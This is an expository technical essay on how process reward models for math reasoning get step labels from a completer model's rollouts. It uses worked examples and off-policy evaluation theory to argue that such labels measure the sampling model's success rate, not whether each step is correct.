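# Step labels from rollouts: when process supervision measures the sampling model instead of correctness

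## How a step label is computed from rollouts

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, usually a language model's solution to a mathematics problem. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several solutions, to steer a search through partial solutions, or as the reward when they train a language model further. A PRM learns from labeled steps. Human experts can supply the labels, but since 2023 many developers have used a language model instead. The model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the label depends on how often the final answer is correct.

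### Outcome and process supervision

The method grew out of a simpler one, outcome supervision, which labels each solution by its final answer alone. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., OpenAI, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 grade-school problems, and used outcome supervision to train a "verifier" to tell good solutions from bad. A model trained this way is called an outcome reward model (ORM). The labels are easy to produce because a program can compare each answer with a key. But as the paper notes, some solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and the verifier learns from them as if they were sound.

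Process supervision labels every step instead of only the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first full comparison of process and outcome supervision. It compared a language model trained on final answers with one trained to imitate complete human-written solutions. The models got the final answer wrong about equally often (23.5% and 22.3% of the time, respectively). Among solutions with correct final answers, human checkers found a faulty step in 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model and 11.4% of those from the other, though the checkers disagreed enough that the ranges overlap. In one such solution, a man uses six face masks a day, and the model multiplies six by two because "there are 2 days in a day", reaching the correct total of 12.

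To train a PRM, the DeepMind team asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each solution. A step was a major mistake if it contained false information or if the solution could be corrected only by undoing that step. The team discarded about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed or the problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison on a far larger scale, using competition problems from the MATH dataset. Their annotators rated steps positive, negative or neutral and, for most of the data, stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. On recent American science and mathematics exams, selecting from 100 samples with a PRM trained on PRM800K gave a right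 answer for 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for an ORM and 61.3% for majority vote.

Step labels looked worth having, but they were expensive. Lightman and colleagues collected over a million raw labels to end up with 800,000, screened every annotator with thirty test questions, and saw "no simple way to automate process supervision". *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) points out that, for a fixed number of solutions, longer solutions raise the cost of labelling steps but not of labelling outcomes. Harder problems make this worse because their solutions are longer and fewer people can check them. The review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (August 2026) still describes getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for PRMs.

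*Math-Shepherd* (Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues, 2023) changed what a step label means to avoid the expense of human labeling. It defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", which a computer can estimate using only an answer key.

### Four steps and thirty-two rollouts

Suppose a shop sells pens at 3 dollars and notebooks at 5 dollars, and Maya buys 12 items for 46 dollars. How many notebooks did she buy? The answer is 5, which leaves 21 dollars for 7 pens.

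Suppose a language model, the generator, writes the four-step solution in the table below. It makes an error in step 3, where it multiplies the 12 by 3 but not the *n*. A prefix is the problem plus all steps up to and including a given step, so this solution has four prefixes. A model called the completer, written μ, then writes eight continuations of each prefix, called rollouts, that each end in a final answer. The completer can be the same model as the generator. A program checks all 32 answers against the key. The counts here are illustrative.

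| Step | Text | Valid? | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let *n* be the notebooks; then there are 12 − *n* pens. | Yes | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2 | The bill gives 3(12 − *n*) + 5*n* = 46. | Yes | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | Expanding, 36 − *n* + 5*n* = 46, so 36 + 4*n* = 46. | No | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | Then 4*n* = 10, so *n* = 2.5. | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The soft label is the fraction of rollouts that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one of them does, and 0 otherwise. With $K$ rollouts from step $t$, final answers $a_{t,1},\dots,a_{t,K}$ and the key's answer $a^*$:

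$$y_t^{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_{t,j}=a^*],\qquad y_t^{\text{hard}}=\max_{j}\ \mathbb{1}[a_{t,j}=a^*]$$

The PRM reads each prefix and returns a score $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to make the cross-entropy loss small, summed over the $T$ steps of each solution:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,y_t\log r_t+(1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\big]$$

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (October 2026) still gives this loss on soft labels as the typical set-up. But in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team kept cross-entropy for hard labels, used squared error for soft ones, and deleted every step after the first one labelled 0.

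Generating rollouts takes computing time. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports an average of 8.8 steps per solution and 625 tokens (word fragments) per full rollout. If each step gets eight rollouts, and the average rollout covers half the solution, labelling one solution takes about 22,000 tokens.

### Value and correctness

Behind the soft label there is a probability. The value of step $s_t$ in a solution to problem $x$ is the chance that the completer reaches the right answer from there:

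$$Q^{\mu}(x,s_{1:t})=\Pr(\text{final answer correct}\mid x,\,s_{1:t},\ \mu\text{ writes the rest})$$

Eight new rollouts from the same prefix might give a different count, but over many repetitions the soft label averages $Q^{\mu}$. The hard label averages $1-(1-Q^{\mu})^K$, the chance that at least one of $K$ rollouts succeeds. If the completer reaches the correct answer from some step one time in ten, the hard label is 1 in 57% of cases with eight rollouts and in more than 99% with sixty-four.

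Cross-entropy is smallest when the score equals the average label, so a PRM with enough data and capacity learns to predict these probabilities. Step 3 in the table is wrong, but a PRM that gave it a score of 0.1 would incur a loss of 2.30 against the hard label, compared with 0.11 for a score of 0.9, so training pushes the PRM towards giving the faulty algebra a high score.

A step is correct if it is valid given the problem and the steps before it, regardless of which model μ continues the solution. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) objects to rollout labels mainly because correctness belongs to the reasoning itself and should not change with the sampling model. Value can fall and later recover within a solution, but *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) assigns correctness to whole prefixes, so a prefix that contains an error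 stays incorrect however it continues.

Step 3 is a false positive, a wrong step that the hard label marks as correct. In two of the eight rollouts, the completer gets two and a half notebooks, goes back, expands the bracket properly and finishes with 5. Xie and colleagues attribute false positives to this kind of self-correction. The DeepMind annotators would have marked the step as a mistake because the right answer is reachable only by undoing it, which a count of right answers doesn't take into account.

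A false negative is a correct step that is labelled incorrect. Suppose the generator writes a different second step: "The pens cost a multiple of 3, so 5*n* leaves the same remainder as 46 when divided by 3, and *n* must be 2, 5 or 8." This step is unusual but valid, and only *n* = 5 gives 12 items. A completer trained on few such arguments might answer 2, the first candidate, in all eight rollouts, which would make both labels 0. A stronger completer given the same step checks all three candidates against the total of 12 and answers 5 every time, so both labels are 1.

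Zihan Wang, Yunxuan Li and colleagues (2024) warned of this second error in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, noting that an imperfect completer makes steps look worse than they are. In their experiments, ranking solutions by their highest step scores worked better than ranking them by their lowest, the reverse of what one would expect with clean labels. A more capable completer should reduce this error. But a completer that rarely fails after a good step is probably also good at repairing a bad one, so false positives may well rise as false negatives fall.

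*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the literature uses "PRM" both for models of step correctness and for models that predict eventual success. Zhang and colleagues reserve the name for models of step correctness and call the others value models. They argue that training a PRM on rollouts in effect produces a value model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), cites earlier work to suggest that step correctness and eventual success could be "orthogonal".

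That seems too strong for school mathematics, where a mistake usually lowers the success rate. In the table, the rate falls from 0.75 to 0.25 at the faulty step. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORMs, trained only on final-answer labels, agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels (77%). They cautioned that this might not hold outside mathematics, or where wrong steps often lead to right answers.

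### Best-of-N and ProcessBench

Developers test PRMs in two main ways, and a PRM that has learned value instead of correctness can look quite different on each.

In best-of-N, a generator writes N solutions to a problem, and the reward model scores them and selects the top-scoring one as the answer. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of problems for which that answer is right. A PRM scores each step, so the step scores must be combined into one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, while Math-Shepherd used the lowest. Best-of-N accuracy is usually reported alongside majority voting and pass@N. Majority voting picks the most common answer among the N solutions and needs no reward model. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is right, which is the upper limit on best-of-N accuracy.

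Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then fell. They suspected that a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly scores highly. The bigger limitation here is that best-of-N checks only final answers, so a solution with flawed reasoning like that in the face-mask example counts as a full success if its answer is correct. A PRM that predicts well whether final answers are correct can therefore do well on best-of-N even if it is poor at finding mistakes.

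*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly tests the ability to find mistakes. It collects 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to problems from GSM8K, MATH, and the harder, olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each solution or declared it free of errors. Three annotators, out of at most five, had to agree on the label, and the roughly 30% of solutions without such agreement were discarded. In one entry, the third step relies on the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so the correct answer is step three. Later steps are ignored because it is unclear what it would mean for a step to be correct when it follows validly from a false one.

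A threshold converts a PRM's step scores into an answer for the test. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for instance, takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error and treats the solution as correct if no step does. On the notebook problem, a PRM that reproduced the soft labels would correctly identify step 3 as the error. If it reproduced the hard labels instead, it would identify step 4, and the test would count this as a failure, with no partial credit for being only one step late.

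The headline figure is an F1 score. If $a_e$ is the accuracy on solutions with an error (the exact step must match) and $a_c$ the accuracy on fully correct ones, then

$$F_1=\frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e+a_c}$$

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A model that labels every solution correct has $a_c$ = 100% and $a_e$ = 0, so its F1 is 0. Zhang and colleagues report that a PRM trained on PRM800K reached 53.1% on the erroneous GSM8K solutions and 95.3% on the correct ones. Its F1 is 68.2, lower than the ordinary average of 74.2.

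The annotation also found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions with a right final answer on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A rollout is also a model-written solution that a program grades by its final answer, so on hard problems a substantial share of the "successes" behind a label may contain errors of their own and may not have corrected an earlier wrong step.

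### Whose success?

A rollout label records how often one particular model, sampling in its usual way, gets from a given step to the answer in the key. This is the right measure for some purposes. A developer who searches with μ needs partial solutions that μ can finish, and whether every line is correct is secondary. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose value over correctness in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* because they wanted to find the point at which a model's long chain of reasoning becomes unrecoverable. A step-by-step checker can flag a different point when the model revises its earlier work.

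A label computed from rollouts is the wrong quantity when the reader wants to know whether an argument holds. A student or an auditor reading the notebook solution needs to know that the expansion is wrong, and won't be sampling eight continuations of step 3.

The label can also measure the wrong quantity when a different model will continue from the step. The strong completer can finish the remainder argument quickly but the weak one gets stuck, so a PRM trained on the weak completer's labels would steer the strong one away from a method it could use. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues raised a related worry that labels tied so closely to the model that produced them would not carry over to steps written by other models. The harm depends on how much the completer differs from the model the PRM is meant to guide. This is a problem in off-policy evaluation, the branch of statistics and reinforcement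 learning that uses data from one decision-maker to estimate how well another would do.

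## What off-policy evaluation says about these labels

A policy is a rule for choosing the next action. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give medical treatment and online advertising as typical uses of off-policy evaluation, because a bad policy there can be dangerous or costly to try. For rollout labels, the policies are language models, an action is the next step of a solution, and the data are the rollouts that the completer μ generated.

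The soft label is an unbiased estimate of $Q^{\mu}$, the probability that μ succeeds from a given prefix, so it needs no correction when used for that purpose. The labels become off-policy only when someone treats them as estimates of something else, which the usual notation makes easy to do. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer is correct given the problem and the steps so far, but its formula does not specify which policy finishes the solution. *SCAN* (2025) calls the fraction of successful rollouts a "correctness score".

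A reader could interpret a step label computed from rollouts as the success rate of the model in training (the policy π), the success rate of an ideal solver, or a judgment of whether the step is correct. Off-policy evaluation helps a good deal in estimating the trained model's success rate and a little in estimating the ideal solver's. It doesn't help in judging whether the step is correct unless someone first expresses correctness as the value of some policy.

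### A correct step with a low label

Take the problem of adding up 1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + … + 1/(99·100). One solution contains this step, which is correct:

- **Step A:** "The *k*-th term is 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), for *k* from 1 to 99."

The key move from here is to split each term into 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1). Neighbouring terms then cancel and leave 1 − 1/100, or 99/100. Suppose the completer makes this move in 10% of its rollouts, always gets the right answer when it does, and never does otherwise. A second solution contains a wrong step:

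- **Step B:** "Each term is 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), so the sum collapses to 1 − 1/99."

Here the hard part is done and only the last fraction is off. Suppose the completer spots the slip and repairs it in 90% of its rollouts. (All these percentages are illustrative.)

With eight rollouts, A gets a positive hard label with probability 0.57, and B gets one almost surely. The soft labels average 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Sampling noise explains little of the reversal, because A would have at least as many successes as B only about six times in 100,000. More rollouts would make the soft labels more precise, but they would still rank B, the wrong step, higher, because the completer succeeds more often from B.

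### Reweighting the rollouts

Suppose a better model, π, makes the key move from A 95% of the time and, like μ, always succeeds after making it. Its value at A is then 0.95. Can a developer estimate that value from μ's rollouts?

The classical tool is importance sampling, which Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, brought to this problem. Each rollout counts in proportion to how much likelier π was to write it than μ. Write $R$ for the outcome of a rollout (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and $c_i$ for the prefix before step $s_i$. Then

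$$Q^{\pi}(x,s_{1:t})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\,w\,R\,\big],\qquad w=\prod_{i=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi(s_i\mid c_i)}{\mu(s_i\mid c_i)}$$

The identity holds because multiplying μ's probability of a rollout by $w$ gives π's probability of the same rollout. The product starts at step $t+1$ because step $t$, the step being labeled, is already written when the rollout begins.

For step A, a successful rollout gets the weight 0.95/0.1 = 9.5, and a failed one gets 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06. Successes occur 10% of the time and contribute 9.5 each, so the average is 0.95, the correct value. But the standard error over eight rollouts is about 1.0, which is larger than the value being estimated. In 43% of cases no rollout succeeds and the estimate is 0. With one success it is 9.5/8 = 1.19, which is too large to be a probability. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 800 rollouts.

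Precup and colleagues also describe a weighted version, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rollouts. It is biased but often more stable, because a rare rollout with a huge weight now inflates the denominator too. Thomas and Brunskill show that the bias is towards the *old* policy's value. With a single rollout, the weight cancels, so the estimate equals the old policy's value on average. As rollouts accumulate, that average moves towards the new policy's value. For step A, it is 0.10 with one rollout, 0.55 with eight, and 0.95 in the limit.

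With eight rollouts, this weighted estimate is 0 if every rollout fails and at least 0.96 if any succeeds, so it is nearly the same as the hard label. The hard label therefore happens to approximate a reweighting towards a much stronger solver in this example, though B's hard label shows that it can also accept steps it should reject.

Precup and colleagues also give a per-step form of the estimator for the many tasks where rewards arrive along the way. It weights each reward only by the ratios for the choices made before it, since later choices could not have affected it. *Doubly Robust Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025), which applies off-policy estimators to tree search, notes that this reduces variance most for long sequences. It doesn't help with rollout labels, because their only reward comes at the end, when a program checks the answer. Every ratio therefore stays in the product, and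 the per-step form gives the same number as the plain one.

All of this assumes that the developer can look up both models' probabilities. *OTROPE* (2026), which presents a method for off-policy evaluation of language models, notes that companies selling access to a model through an interface often withhold these probabilities. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) faces the same problem when the data come from a mixture of policies, and uses a learned model of the data in place of the missing probabilities. Tree backup, an estimator from Precup and colleagues, never uses the sampler's probabilities, but it needs each state and action to recur many times in the data, and a page of mathematics seldom recurs word for word.

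### Doubly robust estimates

The weights do so much damage because they multiply the whole outcome. If a developer already has a rough prediction of the outcome, the weights need only multiply the prediction's error. This is the idea of the doubly robust estimator, which Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended from single decisions to sequences. Let $\hat Q$ be a model's guess at π's value after a step, $\hat V(c_i)$ the average of those guesses over the steps π might write next, and $\rho_i$ the ratio π/μ for step $i$. Starting from $D_{T+1}=R$ and working backwards through the rollout,

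$$D_i=\hat V(c_i)+\rho_i\,\big[D_{i+1}-\hat Q(c_i,s_i)\big]$$

The final $D_{t+1}$ is the estimate. The name refers to its two safeguards. The estimate is unbiased if the developer knows μ's probabilities, however bad the guesses are, and it is close to the truth if the guesses are good, even with poor probabilities.

Suppose $\hat Q$ is 0.9 after the key move and 0.1 after anything else. Then $\hat V$ at step A is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. A successful rollout adds 9.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.95 to that estimate, and a failed one subtracts about 0.006. The correction averages 0.09, so the total is 0.95. The standard error over eight rollouts falls from 1.0 to 0.10.

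The table compares these estimates of π's value at A, all from eight rollouts. Root mean squared error combines bias and variance.

| Estimate of 0.95 | Average | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label, uncorrected | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| Importance sampling | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Doubly robust | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
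| Eight new rollouts from π | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Plain importance sampling removes all the bias, but with fewer than twelve rollouts its error is larger than that of the uncorrected label. Thomas and Brunskill argue for this reason that an unbiased estimator is often the wrong goal. They combine weighted importance sampling with doubly robust estimation, accepting a little bias for much less variance.

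The experiments support the general picture, but the results depend heavily on how good the fitted model's guesses are. Jiang and Li tested their doubly robust estimator on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, with up to 100 decisions per attempt. When they suitably split 5,000 recorded attempts between fitting the model and estimating the value, the estimator beat both kinds of importance sampling for all four target policies. In a sailing problem, weighted importance sampling did as well in two of four cases. Thomas and Brunskill built two problems. In one, the fitted model settles on the wrong answer, so estimates from the model alone stop improving however much data is added. In the other, the model is soon right, and the doubly robust estimators only add noise to its estimates.

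For mathematical solutions this is nearly the whole matter. Jiang and Li prove a limit on what any unbiased estimator can achieve when histories branch and never rejoin. Its variance is at least

$$\sum_{i=1}^{H+1}\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_{1:i-1}^{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_i(V(c_i))\big]$$

where $H$ is the number of decisions, $\rho_{1:i-1}$ is the product of the ratios so far, and $\mathrm{Var}_i$ is the uncertainty about where the last action led. In a medical trial that uncertainty is large. In a written solution there is none, because adding a given step to a given prefix always produces the same longer prefix, and the key settles the outcome. Every term is zero. So the theory does not rule out a precise estimate from a handful of rollouts, provided the value model is already right.

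A model that correctly predicts π's success after each step is what the developer was trying to train in the first place. Computing $\hat V$ also requires averaging over every step π might write next. There are too many to list, so the developer would have to sample them from π.

### Long solutions

Step A needed one unlikely move. Suppose a harder problem needs five in a row, each with the same odds. The completer then succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, while π succeeds 77% of the time, so each completer success gets a weight of 9.5⁵, or about 77,000. Eight rollouts will almost surely all fail, giving an estimate of 0, but a single success would raise the estimate to nearly 10,000. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about six million rollouts.

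Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, named this problem the curse of horizon: the weight is a product over steps, so its variance can grow exponentially with their number. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, put it as a bound. If π is never more than $C$ times as likely as μ to take an action, then for outcomes between 0 and 1 the error of importance sampling over $n$ rollouts of $H$ actions is, up to a constant and with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

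$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{H}}{n}\log\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

The bound stays moderate only if $C - 1$ is on the order of $1/H$, so π has to be almost the same model as μ. Suppose each token is an action and a rollout has 625 tokens, the average length of a full rollout in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*. Then a ratio of at most 1.01 per token allows weights of up to about 500, and a ratio of at most 1.05 allows weights of up to about 17 trillion.

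The doubly robust estimator helps less here than it did for a single move. After the first of the five moves, π's chance of success is 0.81 and the completer's is 0.0001. A value model trained on the completer's labels would therefore estimate almost zero where it should estimate 0.81. Jiang and Li note that the doubly robust estimator reduces to importance sampling when all the value estimates are zero.

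Liu and colleagues found a way to avoid exploding weights in some problems. If a reward depends only on the current state and action, it is enough to reweight single visits instead of whole paths. For example, one policy might step clockwise around a ring of states 90% of the time, and another anticlockwise 90% of the time. Over a long walk their paths look very different, and the weights of whole paths can grow exponentially with the length of the walk. But by symmetry both policies visit every state equally often, so the weight of a single visit is 9 or 1/9 however long the walk is.

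Two quantities express the difference. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, who use them to study which rollout quantities make sound training rewards, define *trajectory concentrability* as the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities of any complete sequence τ. *State-action concentrability* is the largest ratio between their probabilities of passing through any one state $c$ and taking action $s$ there:

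$$C_{\text{traj}}=\sup_{\tau}\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\mu(\tau)},\qquad C_{\text{sa}}=\max_{i}\,\sup_{c_i,\,s_i}\frac{P_\pi(c_i,s_i)}{P_\mu(c_i,s_i)}$$

$C_{\text{sa}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{traj}}$, and it can be exponentially smaller because many paths may lead through the same state. On the ring, $C_{\text{traj}}$ grows ninefold with every step of the walk, while $C_{\text{sa}}$ stops growing with the length of the walk once each policy has settled into visiting every state equally often.

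When a language model writes a solution, its state is the entire prefix, so unlike walks around the ring, two different prefixes never become the same state later. Jia and colleagues observe that the two coefficients are essentially equal when the actions are tokens, because the last state contains the whole sequence. In the example with five moves, both are about 77,000.

Jiang and Li show that estimation gets easier when different histories lead to a shared state, so a developer might try merging equivalent prefixes, such as two solutions that have both reached 4*n* = 10. This seems feasible for school algebra. But deciding whether two half-finished arguments are equivalent requires deciding what each has validly established, which is close to the judgment the labels were meant to supply. A completer may also well continue differently after a sloppy derivation of 4*n* = 10 than after a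 clean one.

### Moves the completer never makes

Every guarantee so far depends on coverage. Precup and colleagues require the sampling policy to give every action a probability above zero. Thomas and Brunskill require only that the target policy have probability zero wherever the sampling policy does. When this weaker condition fails, the ratio π/μ is a positive number over zero, which Jiang and Xie treat as infinite.

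In practice, no infinity appears if the completer never splits the fraction. All its rollouts from A fail, so every weighted outcome is 0 and the estimate is 0 however many rollouts are run. The spread between rollouts is also 0, which makes the estimate look certain even though the true value is 0.95. In a different problem, where splitting the fraction doesn't help and π fails too, the completer would produce the same record of failures. No formula applied to that record can therefore distinguish the two problems.

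A doubly robust estimator still produces an estimate here, but the data don't affect it because the key move is missing from the rollouts. The estimate is simply 0.95 times the value model's prediction for the key move, so it is 0.86 if the prediction is 0.9 and 0 if the prediction is 0.

A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, but developers often exclude the least likely tokens when they sample, which sets those tokens' probabilities to zero. Even without that cutoff, eight rollouts from a step will almost never include a continuation that has a one-in-a-million chance.

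Jiang and Xie show that if values depend on a limited set of features in a known, simple way, the data need to cover only those features, not every state. For example, a completer that never splits fractions in sums may split them in integrals, and a value model might apply what it learns from the integrals to the sums. But this generalisation isn't guaranteed, because the theorem assumes a structure that nobody has established for a neural network that evaluates proofs.

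If the labels are meant to measure the trained model π's own value, π should generate the completions, which usually makes off-policy evaluation unnecessary. Hospitals use off-policy evaluation because they can't experiment on patients with a doubtful treatment rule. A developer can run π on a sum of fractions as often as the budget allows, and eight direct rollouts give a standard error of 0.08.

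The difficulty returns when π is unavailable or still being trained. Each training update changes the model, so labels made with last week's version don't describe the current one. Developers also publish PRMs for others to use with models that did not exist when the labels were made. In both cases, how off-policy the labels are depends on how much the two models differ, and the figures above suggest that correcting the labels afterwards is realistic only when the models are very close.

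### The value under an ideal solver

Many writers want the label to estimate the chance that a perfect mathematician would succeed from the step, rather than the chance under a particular policy π. Such a label would not depend on the weaknesses of the model that did the sampling. In *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, Li and Li (2024) say that their PRM should approximate the value under the optimal policy, and they criticise other methods because the gap between the sampling policy and the optimal one biases the estimates.

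Importance sampling can't correct for that gap, because its weights require the ideal solver's probabilities, which nobody has. Li and Li avoid this problem by assuming that an ideal solver at a correct step is far more likely to take a correct next step than a wrong one, and that it succeeds more easily from a correct prefix than from a wrong one. From these assumptions they prove that values rise along a run of correct steps, drop sharply at the first error, and keep falling as wrong steps follow. They then train the PRM to reproduce this ranking, so they don't have to estimate the values. But the correct and incorrect labels that determine the ranking still come from Math-Shepherd's dataset, which was labeled using an ordinary completer.

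They checked the assumptions by using Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of the ideal solver and sampling 32 rollouts from every step of 256 solutions. Correct steps generally had success rates above 0.5 and wrong ones below 0.15, as the ranking requires. This is decent evidence that the assumptions hold for a model that seldom recovers from an error, but it tells us little about an ideal solver, because any solver competent at mathematics can recover.

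A perfect mathematician continuing from step B, where the sum collapses to 1 − 1/99, would correct the last fraction to 1/100 and finish with 99/100. Given something worse, they could ignore the page and start again. As long as there is room left to write, their chance of reaching the right answer is 1 from step A, step B, or a prefix of pure nonsense. The ideal solver's value is therefore the same everywhere and carries no information about any step.

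The proof by Li and Li shows exactly where the ranking goes. For two correct steps $n$ and $m$, with $n$ earlier, they derive

$$Q^*_n-Q^*_m=P^*(\text{step } m \text{ wrong}\mid n)\,\big[P^*(\text{success}\mid m\text{ wrong})-P^*(\text{success}\mid m\text{ correct})\big]$$

where the asterisks refer to the ideal solver. The bracket is negative by assumption, so value rises from $n$ to $m$. If the solver can revise freely, both probabilities in the bracket are 1, the difference is 0, and so are the differences on which the rest of the ranking depends.

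*SCAN* attributes the mismatch between rollout scores and correctness to the completer, which "is not perfect and can make mistakes". That explains A's low label but not B's high one, which comes from the completer reaching the right answer. A perfect completer would raise A from 0.1 to 1 and B from 0.9 to 1. Xie and colleagues report that rollout labels deviate markedly from human ones whatever the completer's ability and however many rollouts it writes, as one would expect if part of the error comes from neither weakness nor noise.

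Bias, variance and poor coverage all affect how far an estimate falls from its target. A developer could eliminate all three problems and estimate the target exactly, but the labels would still measure the sampling model instead of the step's correctness.

### A solver that must build on earlier steps

If a solver always continues correctly from a correct prefix and always continues wrongly from a wrong one, its value is exactly 1 at every correct step and 0 at every wrong one, so value and correctness agree. Li and Li prove a version of this while showing that ordinary PRM training is a special case of their framework.

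So the solver should make no errors in the steps it adds and be unable to revise earlier lines, even wrong ones. From A, it splits the fraction and reaches 99/100. From B, it accepts 1 − 1/99 and answers 98/99. This correctly labels A as 1 and B as 0.

The handicap needs careful wording. A ban on openly contradicting earlier lines is too weak, because the solver could leave B's claim standing, add up the series afresh, and report 99/100. Requiring valid deductions isn't enough either, because a false line contradicts the problem, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including the right answer. The solver has to use what earlier steps have settled instead of working it out again. But requiring it to use every line would cause problems when a line is correct but irrelevant. A sensible rule lies somewhere between the two and would have to specify which earlier lines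 bear on the answer.

Even a well-designed handicap misses some wrong steps. A solver that faithfully builds on the "2 days in a day" of the face-mask solution still gets the correct total, so the step earns a 1. Unsupported steps can also pass. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* counts a step as an error if its conclusion is false *or* does not follow from what came before. A step that states "the sum is 99/100" with no argument is an error by the second criterion, yet any solver that builds on it will finish correctly. Li and Li's condition excludes such cases by assuming that every wrong prefix ends in a wrong answer. Whether that holds depends on the problem and the error as much as on the solver. It is often a fair approximation for a long calculation with a numerical answer, but it does not work for a proof, where the conclusion is known in advance and only the argument is in question.

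Within those limits, the restricted solver lets us estimate correctness with off-policy evaluation, which corrects one kind of labelling error much more easily than the other. We treat the restricted solver as the target policy π and reweight the completer's rollouts. From B, π never repairs the error, so each repaired rollout gets a weight of 0. The remaining rollouts fail anyway, so the estimate is always 0. From A, π always makes the key move, so each success gets a weight of 10, and the standard error over eight rollouts is 1.06. If the completer never makes the key move, there are no successes to reweight.

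A developer can therefore use existing rollouts to show that B is wrong, provided someone reading them can recognise a repair, a task that Xie and colleagues give to a second language model. Xie and colleagues note that a failed rollout is not observable evidence that the earlier step was wrong. But showing that A is valid requires either a completer that makes the missing move or a judge who can see that the step is valid without finishing the solution.

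## Math-Shepherd and the effect of the completing model

Rollout labels caught on with Math-Shepherd, published in December 2023. Peiyi Wang and colleagues borrowed from Monte Carlo tree search, a family of game-playing algorithms that judge a position by playing on from it many times. They justified their definition of a good step by arguing that people and machines reason in order to reach a well-founded result. They conceded that these labels would be noisy, as outcome labels are, but expected a PRM to learn from them anyway. Their models are now long out of date, but their experiments on the labels are still worth going through because they kept the steps fixed and changed the completer.

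### From 30 solutions per problem to 440,000 labelled ones

To get solutions with a realistic mix of good and bad steps, Math-Shepherd fine-tuned two generators, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, for one pass over the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. It then sampled 15 solutions per training problem from each generator and removed duplicates. LLemma-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, wrote eight rollouts from every step of the remaining solutions. This produced about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH.

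Math-Shepherd trained the PRM on hard labels, largely for convenience. It used two special tokens for "has potential" and "no potential", so the PRM could learn by ordinary next-token prediction.

Math-Shepherd fine-tuned its completer, LLemma-7B, on MetaMATH, a dataset built by rewriting the training questions of GSM8K and MATH in many ways. The completer was therefore continuing solutions to problems it had already been trained on.

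### The audit of 160 steps

To check the labels, Peiyi Wang and colleagues annotated 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and compared the annotations with labels from several completers. With LLaMA2-70B, a much larger model also fine-tuned on MetaMATH, hard labels matched the annotations on 86% of steps at four rollouts. An older method, which accepts a step if a language model judges that some step of a reference solution implies it, matched them on 75.6%.

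The sample is small. The 95% margin of error on the 86% would be about five percentage points either way if the steps were independent, but steps from the same solution probably are not. The 86% also describes different, and probably better, labels than those used to train the PRM, which came from a 7B completer with eight rollouts.
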